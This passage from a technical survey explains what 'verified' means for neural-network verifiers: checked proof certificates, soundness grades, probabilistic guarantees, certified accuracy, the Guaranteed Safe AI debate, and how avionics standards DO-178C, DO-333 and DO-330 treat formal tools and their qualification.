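In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it to meet the second. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could prove the checker correct in the language it runs in. Imandra also computes with exact numbers. However, the checker does not yet support the lemmas Marabou uses to tighten bounds, and without them, proofs are practical only for small networks.

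One can also skip the certificate and prove the whole verifier correct. The PICID paper mentions a recent example, Rocq-NN-Roll, a prover written and verified in the proof language Rocq. The prover can handle networks of only a few neurons. For now, there is a clear tradeoff between how much of a verifier is proved correct and how large a network it can handle.

### Proving the method correct once

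A certificate covers one verdict. Singh and colleagues instead prove that a verifier's bound formulas are sound for every network the formulas apply to. Their tool, ProveSound, takes formulas written in a small language called ConstraintFlow. It uses symbols in place of particular weights to represent the part of a network that a formula can involve, then uses an SMT solver to check whether any values of those symbols could violate the computed bounds.

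Suppose a developer mistakenly writes the linear upper bound of an unstable ReLU, u(z − l)/(u − l), as uz/(u − l). With l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, the faulty formula gives an upper bound of 0.5, but the node outputs 1. An SMT solver can find counterexamples like this automatically. For the correct formula, it can prove that none exist, and that proof covers every unstable ReLU in every network.

Singh and colleagues call their procedure bounded verification, and report that it covers networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters in each. A program could also use it to generate formulas automatically, by proposing many candidates and keeping only those that ProveSound accepts.

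ProveSound checks a verifier's mathematics, not its code. Libraries such as auto_LiRPA are too complex for this kind of proof, so a developer has to restate their formulas in ConstraintFlow. The average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA could have gone undetected if the ConstraintFlow version had handled the stride correctly. Checking a certificate requires fewer assumptions about the verifier's internals, but every verdict needs a new check.

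### What the user still has to trust

Each approach depends on different software and leaves different gaps:

| Approach | Software that must be correct | Not covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marabou's original checker | The checker, including its rounding | Preprocessing |
| PICID with Carcara | Carcara | Preprocessing |
| Duong and colleagues | Their checker and Gurobi | The solver's rounding errors |
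| Desmartin and colleagues | Imandra | Proofs that need bound-tightening lemmas |
| ProveSound | ProveSound and its SMT solver | The verifier's code and rounding |

Every certificate depends on a program that reads the network file and the property and turns them into constraints. If the verifier and the checker share a faulty parser, the certificate can be a valid proof about the wrong constraints. The checker should therefore read the original files with separate code. Even then, somebody has to decide whether the property expresses what the engineer wanted.

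As Isac and colleagues acknowledge, the certificates describe an ideal mathematical version of the network, so exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't solve the problem of rounding in the deployed network.

Certificates also cannot settle an "unknown", because the verifier has no complete proof to record. A verifier that runs out of time could still supply certificates for the leaves it has closed. In the worked example, the leaf for x ≤ 0 alone proves the property for half of the input range. Accepting only checked proofs increases the number of unknowns. For PICID, the 71 "proved" verdicts without a passing proof would become unknown, although many of those properties are probably true.

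### Certificates from the fastest tools

Research versions of the fastest verifiers can produce certificates, but their developers do not submit any to VNN-COMP. The tools with the most detailed proofs are much slower. In the PICID study, NeuralSAT settled all 180 ACAS Xu questions and took an average of 76 seconds for each "proved" verdict, while PICID settled 155 and took an average of 618 seconds. But PICID produced proofs that passed checking for 98 of the 135 true properties, compared with 58 for NeuralSAT, whose certificates used the format of Duong and colleagues and took longer to check.

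Isac and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the fast bounding methods that PICID omits because they are hard to prove in detail. A single node is easy to handle because the slopes in α-CROWN are Farkas multipliers in another form. When x is at least 0, slope 0.5 for h₂ gives the bound h₂ ≥ 0.5(x − 0.5), which is half of "h₂ ≥ 0" plus half of "h₂ ≥ x − 0.5". Since y contains −2h₂, doubling those halves gives the multipliers 1 and 1 used above. In a deep network, however, the upper line of each unstable node also depends on that node's limits l and u, which need their own proofs, and those depend on the limits in earlier layers. A complete certificate must include all these proofs, in numbers exact enough to pass the check, whereas α,β-CROWN computes the limits in rounded arithmetic on a graphics processor and doesn't record proofs for them.

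## What the word "verified" can mean

A proof from an incomplete verifier is as conclusive as the same proof from a complete one, because incompleteness only limits which true statements a verifier can prove. In the worked example, α-CROWN proved "y ≤ 0.8" from a bound of 0.75, and the exact calculation proved it from a bound of 0.5. Both proofs guarantee that no x between −1 and 1 gives an output above 0.8. α-CROWN's failure to settle "y ≤ 0.6" doesn't weaken its proof of "y ≤ 0.8".

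The two kinds of tool can produce the same proof. SuperSimple, which never splits a question into cases, computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN. If those bounds settle a question, α,β-CROWN doesn't need to split it either, and both proofs rest on the same calculation. A proof that does need splitting also depends on the code that tracks the cases, which could contain bugs of its own.

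Published uses of "verified" differ in two more important ways: what exactly the tool claims, and how much reason there is to believe it.

### Stating the claim

Six items are enough to state most claims. The right-hand column fills them in for one of the image classifiers that supplied a benchmark for VNN-COMP 2026:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Property | The classifier gives the correct label |
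| Input set | Every image whose colour values each differ by at most 2/255 from those of one particular test image |
| Model of the network | The ONNX file, without the camera or any image processing |
| Arithmetic | Exact real numbers, although the tool itself rounds |
| Tool and version | α,β-CROWN, with the release number |
| Probability | None; the claim covers every image in the set |

A proof is equally good whether it took a second or an hour, so the time limit belongs in the report of an "unknown" rather than on this list. The version matters because the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA affected only the releases before the fix. The third item is easy to overlook. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse an ONNX translation of the trained network, so even the network in the claim may differ from the one the engineers trained.

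### Grades of guarantee

| Grade | Example | Support for the claim | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checked certificate | PICID's proofs, checked by Carcara | A separate program confirmed every step | The checker, or the translation of the question |
| Sound method, unchecked code | PyRAT on a CPU | A mathematical argument that allows for the tool's own rounding | Bugs |
| Sound only over real numbers | α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor | A mathematical argument that ignores rounding | Bugs and rounding |
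| Probabilistic guarantee | Randomised smoothing; the conformal methods in NNV and n2v | A theorem about random samples | Bugs, or an unlucky sample |
| Search that found nothing | SobolBox | No counterexample turned up | Any violation that the search missed |

In the first three grades, "verified" means that no violating input exists, but the support for that claim decreases from one grade to the next. The claim usually concerns the real-number network, so even a checked certificate may not establish practical soundness. The order of the grades is approximate. A heavily tested tool in the third row may deserve more trust than a new one in the second, and a tool can occupy two rows, as PyRAT does because its developers promise floating-point soundness on a CPU but not in its GPU mode.

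SobolBox's "unsat" answers belong at the bottom because it can underestimate the range of possible outputs. Bound propagation computes a range that contains every real output. SobolBox starts from evenly spread sample inputs and improves the most extreme ones with optimisation methods, so its range lies inside the real one and can miss a violation. According to its description in Ladner and colleagues, a special mode for yes-or-no inputs never answers "unsat", because a random search cannot prove that a property holds everywhere. The same reasoning applies to the main mode, which gave 204 such answers in 2026.

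### What the probability refers to

A figure such as "99.9%" can describe very different things. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier f with a new classifier, g, whose label for an input x is the one that f is most likely to give after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has changed x. If that label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, then g gives the same label to every input within distance

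R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

This is a theorem about every input within distance R, including one that an attacker chooses. The certificate can still be wrong because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifying program has to estimate it. The program runs f on, say, 100,000 noisy copies of x and computes a lower limit for p by a method that sets the limit too high in at most one run in 1,000. This 0.1% chance of error comes from the random noise that the program draws. It applies to each image, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten that the theorem does not support.

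The guarantee also applies to g, not f, so the deployed system has to run f on many noisy copies of each input, and even then it only estimates g's answer. De Palma notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) that smoothing is most effective when the limit is on total distance, whereas most of the benchmarks above limit the change in each pixel.

Conformal verification gives a weaker kind of guarantee. In its simplest form, the tool draws m random inputs from the input set, runs the network on them and takes the largest output as its limit. If more than a share ε of all inputs gave outputs above that limit, every one of the m draws must have missed them, and the chance of that is at most

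(1 − ε)ᵐ

For ε = 0.001 and m = 6,905, this is about 0.1%, which gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs stay within the limit. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the tool drew an unrepresentative sample. The share of inputs applies to future inputs, provided that they come from the same distribution as the sample.

Such a claim can be correct even when the property is false. In the worked example, "y ≤ 0.499" fails only for x between 0.499 and 0.501, which is 0.1% of the input range. A guarantee that it holds for at least 99% of uniformly drawn inputs would be true but would not protect against someone who chooses x = 0.5. The counterexamples in SoundnessBench take up a far smaller share of their input sets, so a conformal method would almost certainly miss them too.

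This may be good enough for random sensor noise if the engineer knows its distribution, but it shouldn't count as a proof about every input. Ladner and colleagues say NNV's conformal method can handle larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Their total of 1,028 "unsat" results for NNV does not show how many, if any, came from that method.

### Test images and the whole input space

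Most robustness results concern small regions around selected inputs. For image classifiers, Kaulen and colleagues follow the usual practice of reporting the share of a standard test set for which the verifier succeeded. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images with 3,072 colour values each. Even if a verifier proved robustness to changes of 2/255 for all of them, the proofs would cover less than one part in 10⁵⁵³⁹ of the possible images.

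That fraction is less worrying than it sounds, because nearly all possible images look like random noise. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs the network will never receive. But nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs it will receive, so engineers use regions around known examples instead. A new photograph will almost always fall outside those regions, where no proof applies.

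Results on test images give only a statistical estimate for new photographs. If a verifier proves 66% of 10,000 test images robust, and future photographs come from the same source, it could probably prove between 65% and 67% of them robust. An engineer cannot conclude anything certain about the next photograph from this estimate.

Some properties do cover a whole input space. The cersyve benchmark contains controllers for systems with two to six state variables, and the verifier must determine whether a safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits. Such a proof doesn't depend on a choice of examples. Robustness in its simple form cannot hold everywhere, because a classifier with two labels must have a boundary between them, and a tiny change to an input near the boundary can change its label. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a version that exempts inputs near the boundary.

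### Certified accuracy

Three numbers summarise a classifier's robustness on a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and that a verifier proved robust. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly throughout the allowed changes. Accuracy under attack is the share that it labels correctly and for which an attack found no counterexample. They always come in the same order:

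certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The first inequality holds because a sound verifier proves an image robust only if the image is robust. The second holds because an attack cannot find a valid counterexample where none exists. For every image in the gap between the outer two quantities, the network's label is correct, but the verifier didn't prove robustness and the attack didn't find a counterexample. Unless the verifier itself found one, its verdict on the image was "unknown".

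De Palma's method trains a network to imitate one that already resists attacks, while keeping it easy to verify. De Palma reports these averages as a new state of the art for ReLU networks:

| Images and allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Certified | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 points |
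| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69 points |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23 points |

Newer CIFAR-10 networks do slightly better. Ladner and colleagues list one with 83.54% ordinary and 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, and another with 57.19% and 35.49% at 8/255. Part of the improvement in certified accuracy may come from a longer time limit, 1,000 seconds per image instead of 600. Ladner and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, but counting every timeout as robust gives an upper limit, which puts the second network's true robust accuracy between 35.49% and 36.83%.

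At 8/255, then, verification leaves little doubt about these networks. Their main weakness is that they mislabel more than 40% of unaltered images.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. De Palma's CIFAR-10 classifier at 2/255 imitated another network that had higher ordinary accuracy (88.23%) and higher accuracy under attack (73.26%). Yet the verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the images it tried on the original network, compared with 64.4% for the imitator. The original may well be more robust, but nobody knows, because its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between about 1% and 73%.

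Comparisons like this also require both figures to cover the same images. In one of De Palma's tables, a TinyImageNet classifier has a certified accuracy of 32.6%, measured on only the first 500 test images, and an accuracy under attack of 32.30%. On identical images, a certified accuracy higher than the accuracy under attack would be evidence of a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

### A verified filter for chatbots

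The developers of safeNLP suggest that verified models could act as filters for larger language systems. One of their two classifiers is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, a question that European law requires it to answer honestly. In the form above, a proof about this classifier amounts to the following:

- **Property:** the classifier chooses the positive class.
- **Input set:** the smallest 30-dimensional box around the numerical versions of one sentence's rewordings. The developers generated these by changing characters and words and by asking a language model to paraphrase.
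- **Model of the network:** the small classifier alone, without the language model that turns sentences into numbers.
- **Arithmetic, tool and probability:** real numbers, α,β-CROWN in its 2026 competition version, and no probability.

Even a proof for every box would not show that the filter recognises every way of asking the question, because a new paraphrase may lie outside all the boxes. The violations α,β-CROWN found in this benchmark are also hard to interpret, because a violating point may not correspond to any sentence.

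Komendantskaya breaks the missing argument into steps. The first is to prove a property of the network, which is the only step the verifier performs. The second is to show that the property still means what the engineer intended once it includes the conversion from real objects to numbers and back. The last is to show that the larger program is safe if this component behaves as intended.

Her example is a car that follows another at constant speed. If the gap is larger than v²/(2B), where v is the closing speed and B a braking rate, the network must brake at B or harder. At a closing speed of 20 m/s and a B of 5 m/s², the threshold is 40 metres. It then follows from the equations of motion that the cars never collide. But the last step depends on brakes that can deliver B, so the proof does not cover an icy road. The chatbot filter lacks even the second step, so "verified" describes only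 the small classifier.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A much more ambitious programme aims to produce proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

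One scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Automated search for failures, which is roughly what SobolBox does, is at level 4 or 5. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and an ordinary proof is the case where that bound is zero. At level 10, the verifier also gives a proof short enough for people to read and check.

Even at level 10, the guarantee depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a probability of safety of at least

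(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Critics doubt that a good enough world model is possible. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Dickson also objects that advocates promise failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm, and the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues supports this. But the reply does not answer the main objection, because a 1% limit on failure depends on the world model just as much as a limit of zero.

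*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers that objection with the idea behind every relaxation, which is that the model must be sound but need not be complete. It may allow for things that never happen, as long as it includes everything that can. This is a good answer in principle. But a network verifier derives its relaxation from a known formula, and nobody has such a formula for a human body or an economy, so the soundness of the world model is an assumption that people have to defend with evidence.

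As one example for the programme, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biology this needs is "like a thousand years of progress" away. Ammann proposes a cautious shortcut for viruses, which is to compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and refuse the order if any pair might let the virus in. Ammann accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies, which are false alarms in verification terms. The method still needs a reliable upper limit on how strongly two proteins can interact, and it wouldn't cover DNA that codes for a toxin.

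Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, gives a different reply in the comments on Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would make nothing else. The two replies lead to very different claims:

| Item | Ammann's proposal | Omohundro's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property | No virus that the machine makes can enter a human cell | The machine makes only sequences on the list |
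| Input set | Every possible order | Every possible order |
| Model | The machine, and how proteins interact | The machine, including any physical tampering |
| Left to human judgement | Whether the biology is right | Whether the listed sequences are safe |

Existing methods for software could prove Omohundro's claim, at least if attackers can reach the machine only through its digital interface. The claim is much narrower than "provably safe" because it does not rule out a mistake by the board, or a user who later combines approved fragments into something dangerous. Progress in automated theorem proving makes either proof easier to find, but doesn't help the board decide what belongs on the list.

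In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop that produced the position paper, called the programme "vaporware" and argued that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if its safety were really guaranteed. The argument about monitoring is mistaken, because the proof is conditional on the world model and monitoring can reveal when the world departs from that model. Still, the word "guaranteed" does not convey this condition, and a commenter who works on the programme conceded that the name is a misnomer if the method is only one layer of protection among several. Ammann recommends the method for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

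## What certified avionics demands of a formal tool

Aviation regulators use three documents to decide when a proof may replace a test and what evidence they need about the program that produced the proof. The documents come from the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. DO-178C, published in 2011, covers aircraft software development in general. DO-333 adapts it to formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes verification, and DO-330 covers the tools engineers use.

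Authorities accept all three as one way for a manufacturer, called the applicant, to show that software meets the regulations, but none of them is a law. In the United States, the FAA recognizes them in a circular, *AC 20-115D* (2017). EASA does the same in Europe in the equivalent *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. The two agencies have kept the technical content as similar as they could.

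### Levels and objectives

DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, counts 71 objectives for level A. Each objective states what the applicant has to achieve, but not how to do it.

Most of the objectives apply to the successive steps of the software's development. Engineers turn the requirements for the aircraft system into high-level requirements for the software, then low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then source code, and finally the executable code that runs on the aircraft. They have to check the result of each step against the result of the previous one. Traditionally, they have checked the executable code by testing it.

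Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that avionics projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development activities. They also write that no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements since DO-178B, the previous version of the certification standard, came out in 1992. Regulators therefore have little reason to accept weaker evidence.

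DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an "alternative method" and left it to the applicant to persuade the authority to accept them. Airbus managed this for the A380, though apparently not easily, according to Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). DO-333 replaced that negotiation with stated conditions.

### Soundness without completeness

AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes DO-333's central condition that an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, which means, as it does for network verifiers, that it must never declare a false property true. DO-333 does not require completeness, so a method that often returns "unknown" can still qualify as formal analysis.

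The rule excludes some of the tools described so far. SobolBox reports "unsat" based on samples, and ESC/Java follows each loop for only one iteration, so neither performs formal analysis in this sense. Conformal verification also fails to meet the rule if the applicant claims that its result holds for every input. CROWN meets the rule, at least for a network that computes with real numbers, no matter how many true properties it leaves unproved.

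Cofer stresses that the soundness condition applies to the method, not the tool. The usual evidence for it is a set of peer-reviewed papers. Moy and Ledinot write, more strongly, that DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. The two statements are compatible if "unsound" refers to a tool's design, but the distinction between method and tool matters when the code has a bug. The average-pooling error in auto_LiRPA, for example, was a coding mistake in a tool whose method has a sound published theory. The papers would have satisfied DO-333, and the bug would have been left for tool qualification to find.

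### What the applicant has to justify

A sound method can prove something true about the wrong object. DO-333 therefore asks for evidence about everything between the method and the aircraft.

A formal model usually leaves out details of the real thing. DO-333 allows this if the model is conservative, meaning that whatever is true of the model is also true of what it represents. Joyce illustrates this with a power supply that takes three inputs, x, y and z. An engineer wants to simplify the model by leaving out y. In one version, the power stays off after input z until the next x. That is false of the real system, where y can evidently turn the power on as well, so any proof that relies on it can't be trusted. A conservative version has to allow for the power coming back on at any time after z, so it can prove less, but its proofs hold for the real system.

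A relaxation is conservative in this sense because it includes everything the ideal network can do. But the ideal network is not a conservative representation of the deployed one, because it ignores rounding. An applicant whose verifier assumes exact real arithmetic would therefore need a further argument, such as the error bounds that Murray adds to the margin.

Joyce was unsure what evidence would show that a formal model conservatively represents an informal document. He also points out that many useful models are deliberately not conservative, because engineers build them to find bugs. Such a model can still help during development, but it can't replace tests.

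A proof depends on assumptions about the software's environment, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. Moy and Ledinot write that applicants must know, understand and justify all of these assumptions. Testing on the real hardware is less vulnerable to false assumptions about that hardware, because they may cause a test to fail.

Most proofs are about source code, but a compiler can introduce errors when translating it, so the applicant has to show that the proved properties still hold for the executable code. Airbus does this by analysing the compiler's output, including the effects of the compiler options. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes two alternatives that the company was considering: a separate program that compares source and executable after each compilation, and a compiler that has been proved correct once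 and for all.

A network goes through more translations than a C program, first into a file format such as ONNX and then into code for a particular chip. A proof about the ONNX file would need the same kind of evidence for every later step.

**The requirements.** With tests, engineers measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests have exercised. Gaps can reveal missing tests, missing requirements or code that nobody asked for. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 substitutes four other checks, which Moy and Ledinot describe:

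1. Each requirement has a complete proof, with every assumption justified.
2. The set of requirements is complete: it gives the required output for all input conditions, and the required input conditions for all outputs.
3. The code contains no unintended dependence of an output on an input.
4. The code contains nothing that serves no requirement. DO-333 asks for a review or a non-formal analysis here, since a formal tool would miss some cases.

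The ten ACAS Xu properties would fail the second check, because each one restricts the advice in some region and none states the right advice for every encounter. Proofs of all ten would be valuable evidence about the network, but they could not replace its tests.

### When a property stays unproved

An "unknown" breaks no rule, but it leaves an objective open, and the applicant has to close it some other way.

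The first option is to use a better analysis. Dassault Aviation tried this experimentally on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines of C. The engineers wanted to show that a few hundred internal conditions, mostly limits on the range of a variable, hold even when the inputs are abnormal. Moy and Ledinot report that interval-based analysis in the open-source platform Frama-C proved about 85% of them. A second technique, which turns each condition into a logical formula and passes it to automated theorem provers, proved the rest. With 300 conditions, the first method would have returned about 45 unknowns, and the second would have resolved them all.

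Setting this up took about a person-month of expert work, including writing a few extra assertions about numerical library functions that the analyser could not handle alone. Dassault therefore gained nothing on the first release, but saved roughly a person-month on each later one because engineers could rerun the analysis.

A person can also finish the proof. Caveat, a tool that Airbus has used since 2002, lets an engineer transform an unproved formula step by step and controls each step so that the result remains a proof. This works for a short C function, but nobody could manually guide a branch-and-bound search with millions of open cases.

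If the alarm is false, an engineer may be able to justify it with a written argument, after investigating it much as Delmas and Souyris investigated Astrée's alarms. The last option is to test the requirement instead.

One unknown verdict can bring back much of the testing that proofs were supposed to replace. According to AbsInt's account of DO-333, if engineers use any low-level tests to check a component's low-level requirements, the whole component becomes subject to test coverage analysis. Suppose a verifier proves 39 of a component's 40 low-level requirements and times out on the last. If engineers test that requirement, the tests must reach structural coverage of the entire component. Joyce explains that the committee behind DO-333 took this position because it knew of no practical way to add the coverage from proofs to the coverage from tests. The committee left open the possibility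 that someone would develop one.

The value of a proof depends on whether the tool also proves the component's other requirements. A tool that proves every requirement for half the components saves far more testing than one that proves half the requirements for every component, although both have the same success rate. VNN-COMP awards points per instance, so it does not measure this difference.

Some testing is still necessary even if everything is proved. According to AbsInt, tests on the executable code still have to address problems such as transient hardware faults and incorrect interrupt handling. Souyris and colleagues add that software tests on a new aircraft's computer also find defects in the computer.

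### Three criteria and five levels

DO-330 deals with the possibility that the tool itself is wrong. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody checks the tool's output. Qualification is meant to establish at least as much confidence in the tool as in the process it replaces. An engineer who uses a verifier only to look for bugs, and then runs all the usual tests, doesn't need to qualify it.

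DO-330 can serve other industries as well, so it leaves the choice of level to each one, as AdaCore, a company that sells tools for safety-critical software, points out. For aircraft software, DO-178C gives three criteria:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error. Compilers and code generators are examples.
2. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development process.
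3. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the applicant claims nothing further.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level, or TQL. TQL-1 is the strictest. The table follows Cofer:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Produces part of the aircraft software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
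| Verifies, and justifies dropping other work (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Verifies only (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a verifier's proofs replace tests for level A software. Criterion 1 does not apply, because the verifier's output is a verdict and not part of the airborne software. The tool needs at least TQL-5, because it automates verification and a false proof would hide an error. Whether it needs a higher level depends on what else the applicant wants to omit. If the proofs replace only tests of the same requirements, the applicant can argue for criterion 3, because checking those requirements is the tool's direct purpose. But if the verifier proves that a sum never overflows, and the engineers then remove the code that would have caught an overflow in flight, the proof has changed the airborne software. The tool then falls under criterion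 2 and needs TQL-4.

TQL-4 requires much more than TQL-5, although the two levels are adjacent. For TQL-5, the applicant specifies what the tool must do from the user's point of view and supplies test cases showing that it does. From TQL-4 upwards, the tool has to meet essentially the same objectives as safety-critical software. The applicant therefore needs documents about the tool's own requirements, design and development, which a research group is unlikely to have.

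TQL-5, on the other hand, is undemanding, and under criterion 3 it is the same for level A as for level D. Cofer says that the real requirements for verification tools differ from what formal methods researchers imagine, and advises against raising them because that would discourage the use of formal tools. The advice is reasonable if the alternative is more testing, which also misses errors. But the test cases for TQL-5 could easily miss a rare false proof. For a verifier that supports average pooling, an engineer might write a dozen cases in which the stride equals the window size, and the version of auto_LiRPA with the bug would pass them all. SoundnessBench is a much harder test than anything TQL-5 requires.

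### Caveat at Airbus

Caveat is an example of how narrow a qualification is in practice. Souyris and colleagues report that Airbus qualified it under DO-178B as a verification tool, together with aiT and Stackanalyzer, which compute upper limits on a program's running time and stack use, respectively. Airbus defined a set of representative cases and checked that each tool gave the expected results.

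Airbus uses Caveat for what it calls unit proof. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of a C function as logical formulas that relate its inputs to its outputs, and Caveat tries to prove that the code satisfies them. According to Moy and Ledinot, unit proof has replaced some of the tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. They report that it takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because maintenance is easier.

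Each proof covers one function. If that function calls another, Caveat uses a stand-in for the called function, so it cannot detect whether the person who wrote the call misunderstood what the called function does. The high-level requirements stay informal, and engineers test them. Unit proof does not cover run-time errors such as division by zero, which can invalidate the other proofs, so Airbus has to rule them out separately. Caveat also accepts C only with some restrictions.

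An applicant also cannot buy a tool that is "qualified" in general because, as Cofer notes, authorities grant credit for a tool only within a particular project that needs their approval. The FAA and EASA circulars still let companies with established processes under the older DO-178B, including those for qualifying tools, use them on new projects under certain conditions, one of which is that the processes have no known deficiencies.

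### NASA's trial runs

Few formal tools had been through qualification when DO-333 appeared, so NASA funded several studies to work out what qualification would involve. The first, *DO-333 Case Studies*, came from a task NASA awarded to Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012. It applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation (the theory behind Astrée) to the same two-channel flight guidance system. Model checking explores a system's possible states, and Cofer lists some of the requirements checked this way, such as that exactly one mode is active and that the system moves between modes correctly. The report focuses on the evidence each method provides for DO-178C's objectives and does not attempt a complete certification.

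Between 2014 and 2016, two further teams examined the tools themselves. In *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, Bush, Oglesby and colleagues describe a three-part project. In the first part, they assessed theoretical soundness problems that could affect the qualification of three categories of formal tools. In the second, they simulated the qualification of two real tools, which NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* identifies as Java PathFinder, a model checker, and CodeHawk, an engine for building static analysers. In the third, they looked at ways to reduce risk when engineers chain several formal tools together.

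Tool chains deserve attention, such as the one Marabou and Gurobi formed at VNN-COMP 2023. The 200 unsound results on vision transformers probably arose at the interface between the two programs. Qualifying each program separately might not have revealed the problem, because each could pass its own tests and still misinterpret data from the other.

The second team, from Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa, simulated the qualification of the model checker Kind 2 for NASA. It also investigated a way to avoid qualifying Kind 2 itself, in which Kind 2 writes a certificate for each proof and the applicant qualifies only the program that checks the certificates. Network verifiers could use the same approach with a checker like Carcara. In his slides, Cofer asks of this approach, "What could go wrong?" One answer, as with certificates for networks, is that the model could be translated badly.

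Cofer also considers running two independent tools and comparing their answers, but thinks at least one would probably still need qualification. The average-pooling bug that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared supports this caution.

All of these were exercises, and no certification authority judged whether the evidence was good enough. They remain useful as templates because NASA published the qualification documents for applicants and authorities to study.

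### Neural networks

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace every piece of code to a requirement. They can do this for the code that performs a neural network's arithmetic, which is ordinary software. But the weights determine nearly everything the network does, and they come from training, so no requirement explains why a particular weight has its value.

Structural coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. One input can execute almost every line of a typical network's code, so a single test could come close to full coverage while leaving the network's behaviour unexamined. The coverage rule that makes an unproved property create so much work in ordinary software would add little work for a network, but it would also provide no protection.

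The European regulator, EASA, uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that should fill this gap. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), by EASA and Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, examines what formal methods could contribute. Its example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as an engine bearing, from measurements of the part's condition over time. The estimate helps an airline decide when to replace the part. Collins Aerospace also supplied networks of this kind as a benchmark for VNN-COMP 2022.

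Stability and monotonicity are suitable kinds of property to verify for such an estimator. Stability means that a small change in the measurements changes the estimate by no more than a stated amount. Monotonicity means that the estimate does not rise when an indicator of damage gets worse. A verifier can check both, and an engineer can explain why both should hold. They rule out certain kinds of bad behaviour, but a network that output "500 hours" for every part would satisfy them, so evidence of accuracy still has to come from test data.

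The estimator is also a relatively easy first case because it has a modest number of inputs with physical meanings, and an inspection can catch a bad estimate before it matters. A network that recognises runways in camera images has neither advantage.

Regulators and standards bodies are developing rules for such systems separately from DO-178C. In November 2025, EASA published for comment its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint effort in 2019 to write a development standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that use machine learning.

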